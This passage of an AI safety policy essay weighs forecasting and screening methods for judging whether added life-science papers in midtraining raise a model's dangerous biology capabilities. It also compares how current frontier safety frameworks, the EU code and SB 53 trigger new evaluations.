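
| Miss rate of the forecast | Skip tests after a low forecast | Add tests after a high forecast |
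|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| 5% | 1.59 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 2.04 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 2.94 | 1.50 |
| 50% | 5.62 | 1.72 |
| 78% | 8.13 | 1.93 |

Adding tests is better than ignoring the forecast in every row, even when the forecast misses most crossings. Skipping tests is the cheapest policy only if the miss rate is below about 2.4%, and showing that with 95% confidence would require the method to predict about 120 independent crossings without a miss. For skipping tests to be better than ignoring the forecast, the miss rate must be below 9.6%, which would require about 30 crossings in a row to show. These figures favor skipping because they assume a harm of \$200 million, and an engineered pandemic would do far more harm than that. At \$2 billion, the 9.6% threshold falls to about 1%.

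The developer could also leave the papers out. If its earlier test results still hold without them, this costs only the papers' value. At a miss rate of 20%, leaving them out is the cheapest option if they are worth less than \$1.5 million.

### Screening the life-science papers

In the running example, with a planned 32-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter proxy, it makes sense to start with the method that needs the least compute and use each result to design the next step.

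A classifier with a false-positive rate of 10% flags about 52,000 of the 480,000 papers. Experts read 1,000 of these and find perhaps 88 hazardous ones. If any contain something like the complete virus protocol above, the developer should remove them and search for similar papers, whatever the later steps show about test scores.

The next step is to run attribution on 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged papers. At the rate estimated earlier, computing their gradients on the smaller model takes about 1.5 GPU-hours. Suppose papers on cell culture are three times as common among the papers with extreme scores as in the whole sample. The classifier flagged almost none of them, so they are worth testing directly.

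The developer then does the paired short runs described earlier, which take 3,600 GPU-hours, and three runs without the cell-culture papers, which take another 540. Suppose the full amount of papers raises the smaller model's biology score by 5 points. The gain falls to 4 points when unflagged papers replace the flagged ones, and to 2 when other harmless text replaces the cell-culture papers. Each comparison has a margin of about 2.5 points, so the drop from 5 to 4 is within the margin and the drop from 5 to 2 barely exceeds it. This suggests that the cell-culture papers are the main source of the gain.

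With four more runs at other shares, taking 720 GPU-hours, the developer can fit a mixture law and extrapolate to the planned model. The forecast score might be 55%, with a plausible range from 52% to 61%. The developer's choice depends on where that range lies relative to the alarm score of 60%.

| Forecast range | Main source of the uplift | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 53% to 57% | Any | Train as planned, then run the standard evaluation |
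| 52% to 61% | Any | Train with evaluations at set checkpoints |
| 58% to 66% | Papers the developer can spare | Remove those papers and repeat the short runs |
| 58% to 66% | Papers the developer needs | Keep them for a restricted model |

The example falls in the second row. The developer might write down before the run which score will stop it, then test the model after every 10 billion tokens. Because lowering the learning rate improves scores by itself, the developer should make a copy at each checkpoint, train it on about 5 billion more tokens while lowering the learning rate, and test that copy. This takes about 700 GPU-hours per checkpoint.

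If the developer removes papers, the short runs need repeating because the remaining papers may contain the same facts.

To produce a restricted model, the developer trains the general model without the papers, then trains a second model with them, starting from the same pretraining checkpoint. Only vetted biologists get access to the second model, and its weights stay private. The developer doesn't claim that this model lacks dangerous capabilities, and relies on access controls and security instead.

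The whole screen takes about 4,900 GPU-hours, and the planned midtraining run takes about 7,000. At this size, a developer with good security might as well train the model and test it. The screen is much smaller relative to training for a model like Beam, whose reinforcement learning alone took about 7 million GPU-hours. Even a screen that needed ten times the compute would use less than 1% of that.

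### When the methods disagree

Averaging the methods would be a mistake, because they measure different things and fail for different reasons.

If the classifier flags many papers but the short runs show no gain, the smaller model may have already learned the material or may be too small to learn it. The developer should treat the question as open until the pair of runs at 32 billion parameters also shows no gain.

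If the classifier flags little but the short runs show a clear gain, the developer should trust the runs more, because they measure learning directly. For the same reason, a removal experiment should count for more than an attribution score. The developer should still use the placebo of false rewrites to check that the short runs haven't just made the model better at guessing.

An alarm from any one method should be enough to justify extra tests. If two methods each miss 20% of crossings and their errors are independent, both will miss the same crossing only 4% of the time. False alarms rise from 10% to 19%, which adds some unnecessary testing. In practice the benefit will be smaller, because proxy runs, mixture laws and attribution here all use the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same exam. All three will therefore miss any skill that neither the model nor the exam can reveal.

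### What triggers a new evaluation today

Most triggers in current safety frameworks are elapsed time, more compute or greater capability. A change in training data counts only through its effect on capability.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July, the company publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The rules on timing contain no separate trigger for new data. A forecast would have carried more weight under an earlier version, in which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since February 2026, the policy has treated its strictest safety standards as recommendations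 for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

OpenAI evaluates models during development as well as before release, according to its *Preparedness Framework*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising that framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for the Californian and European rules, applies its risk assessments to models the company has already deployed externally and, in some cases, internally. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That is the right time for a forecast, but the proposal concerns reinforcement learning, and the life-science papers enter in midtraining.

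Under the data trigger in METR's template, a developer must move to fuller evaluations and safeguards if it specially trains a model on chemical or biological data, more than is typical for a language model. It is unclear whether the running example qualifies, because life-science papers make up 4% of the phase, but science PDFs already made up about 5% of the midtraining mix in *Olmo 3*. An addition like this would not set off the template's compute trigger, which is a fourfold increase in compute since the last full evaluation. METR also asks developers to write a safety case before scaling up a leading model, using test results and scaling laws to argue that the next round won't cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. A forecast of a mixture's uplift could be part of that safety case.

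In the European Union, the most detailed text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories run light evaluations at trigger points they choose. The chapter's examples of trigger points involve time, compute, stage of development, user access and the model's tools, but not training data, though a signatory could still choose the start of midtraining.

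Signatories must update their report on a model if its capabilities "have changed or will change materially". The listed examples are further post-training, new tools and more computation when the model answers. New midtraining data would also count if it changed capabilities materially, though it isn't listed. Because the wording covers future changes, a forecast could trigger an update. If the change is deliberate, signatories must complete the full risk assessment before putting the changed model on the market. They must also act before proceeding with development if they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon be unacceptable.

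The code gives little support for replacing tests with forecasts. Signatories can drop some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model at least as safe as one already assessed. But they must have run the relevant benchmarks, and the new model's scores must be no higher than the assessed model's, apart from negligible error or minor increases that add no material risk. Signatories must also consider how accurate similar assessments have been when they set safety margins, and forecasts of mixture uplift have no such history.

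Many developers would fall outside these rules. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above $10^{25}$ training operations. By the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training a 32-billion-parameter model on the 5.9 trillion tokens of *Olmo 3* would take about $1.1\times10^{24}$ operations, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to \$1 million for violating them (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Writing a data trigger into a framework might therefore make it enforceable. But Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks and found mostly vague commitments, with thresholds often expressed in words such as "severe" or "acceptable", which can't be compared with a forecast in percentage points.

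### What laboratories disclose about filtering

The European Commission's code lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure, though its example is removing data that might give a model bad tendencies, not data that might give it dangerous knowledge. Signatories give the EU's AI Office only a high-level description of their training data, and they may leave sensitive details out of the public summary.

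Laboratories' voluntary disclosures are uneven. An outsider trying to forecast the effect of a new addition would most need to know how much hazardous text the existing mixture contains, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI have not disclosed that figure. Anthropic reported how well its experimental filters worked, OpenAI gave only a rough ratio between the biology data of two models, and Reflection AI named the kinds of filter it used for Beam. O'Brien and colleagues came closer by reporting the share of documents they removed at each stage.

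### Screen the data or test the model?

The best argument for screening is that attackers find it harder to teach a model knowledge it never learned than to restore knowledge its developer suppressed after training. A dangerous model is also a risk before release because, as Bowen and colleagues point out, thieves or insiders could take the version without safeguards. Commercial pressure is another reason to screen, since a company that has spent months and millions of GPU-hours on a model will find it harder to give up the model than to leave a batch of papers out of the training data.

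The case against screening data before training is that every serious developer has to evaluate the finished model anyway, and that evaluation measures the combined effect of data, scale and post-training. Few people can judge virology papers, and reading flagged documents takes time they could spend designing better tests. Screening can also deprive a model of useful scientific knowledge if nervous developers discard whatever a classifier flags.

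Much of this disagreement depends on whether the developer still relies on the claim that its model lacks the dangerous capability. OpenAI can no longer make that claim about its strongest models in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* describes Astra as OpenAI's first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold, and the company responded with stronger safeguards. A forecast that another batch of code would add two points to a hacking test would hardly change what OpenAI has to do, so its effort is better spent testing those safeguards.

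Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so its main remaining protection is a lack of dangerous capability. A classifier scan and a few paired training runs are therefore worth the money before each large addition of biology or security text. The developer should run the full evaluation on the finished model even if the scan and paired runs find nothing.
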